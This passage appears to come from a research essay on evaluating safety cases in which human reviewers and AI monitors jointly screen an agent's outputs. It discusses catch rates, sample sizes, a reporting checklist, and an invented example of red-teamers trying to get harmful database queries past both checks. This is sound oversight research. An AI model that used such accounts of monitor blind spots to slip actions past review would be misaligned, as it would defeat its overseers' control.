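Gradual change is harder to handle, and Bensalem and colleagues list it as an open problem. For instance, users may find new ways to misuse a system that nobody has altered. A score therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of changes that invalidate it. Clymer and colleagues recommend approving systems for a limited period, having auditors monitor them, and withdrawing approval at once if new evidence undermines the safety case.

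Regular retests have to be large enough to detect a decline. With 100 harmful test cases, the 95% margin of error on a 78% catch rate is about eight points, so a fall to 73% could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to four points takes about 400 cases.

### When a low capture rate makes human review look worthless

A developer could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that human review adds nothing, since the rules tested by Xu et al. and Shi et al. captured almost none of the headroom.

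Josef Chen's results apply to the four particular rules he tested for choosing among 15 language models. The best rule captured 9% of the gap between the best single model and the union score, with a 95% interval from −67% to 50%. Two rules did worse than always using the best single model. The fourth had GPT-5-mini choose after reading a summary of each model's strengths. It chose the same model for every question and captured none of the gap.

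All four rules chose a model based on the text of the question, so their results provide little evidence about a rule that can compare the answers or check the reasons behind them. The interval for the best of the four rules also includes a gain of half the gap.

Capture rates are also based on accuracy, so a reviewer who stops a few disasters but raises many false alarms could have a negative capture rate and still be worth employing. A developer who wants to remove human review therefore needs to compare the harm that gets through with and without it at each level of severity.

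Reasons other than accuracy could also justify human review, even if the headroom were zero. Someone may need to answer for a decision, explain it to the person it affects, or have the authority to stop the system. A reviewer may also notice a problem that the test question didn't cover, such as a task that nobody should have given the agent.

Human review can serve purposes other than catching harm, such as accountability, but these need their own evidence, and the developer can't count them as harm caught. If the purpose is accountability, the safety case should show that a named person has the time, information and authority to refuse, and that a refusal stops the system. Reviewers who approve everything without reading it provide neither accountability nor detection.

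### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a developer should report with a union score, and what is known about the 78% in the sample argument.

| | What to report | For the 78% |
|---|---|---|
| **Four cells** | Counts for harmful and harmless cases, by type and severity | Both right 49.8%, only AI right 15.5%, only human right 12.7%, both wrong 22.0%, with harmful and harmless cases pooled |
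| **Chance baseline** | The union score with random guesses in place of the human | About 83% on the three datasets about deception, sabotage and unsafe actions, where the union score with the humans was about 78% |
| **Held-out gain** | The gain of a real procedure over the better single source on new cases, with its interval | −0.3 points on average for the tested rules |
| **Assisted accuracy on AI errors** | How often reviewers are right when the AI is wrong and they see its output | 20.6% with candidate answers, against 36.7% without help |
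| **Costs** | The cost of misses, false alarms and review time | The developer has to supply these |
| **Shared failures** | Their number, severity and likely causes | About 870 items, 39% of the test items on Liar's Bench |
| **Expiry date** | A date, and the changes that would invalidate the score sooner | Valid only for Sonnet 4.6 and similar online raters |

These figures don't support the claim that harmful outputs are caught.

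A developer could write a more defensible argument around the same percentage. With invented figures, it might read:

> The agent writes and runs queries on a restorable copy of our customer database. We block a query if either the reviewer or the AI monitor objects. Reviewers decide before they see the monitor's verdict. In a test with 400 harmful queries, this rule stopped 312 (78%, 95% interval 74% to 82%), including all 60 that would have exposed customer data. It also blocked 6% of harmless queries, which we can tolerate. Outside testers spent two weeks trying to get harmful queries past both checks. They succeeded with one type of query, and we have removed the agent's permission to run it. These results expire on 1 June, or earlier if we change the agent, the monitor, the reviewers or the agent's permissions.

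Here the 78% is the catch rate of a procedure the company actually uses, and the argument includes an explanation of why most of the misses do limited damage. For example, the company can reverse a deletion by restoring the database.

The company can't reverse the exposure of customer data, so the argument is weakest for queries that would expose it. The two checks together caught all 60 of these queries in the test, but the true miss rate could still be up to about 5%. If a single exposure would be unacceptable, the company could remove the personal details from the copy. It could also add a third check, but to try it out, the company would first need to find queries of this kind that get past the other two, and the test produced none.
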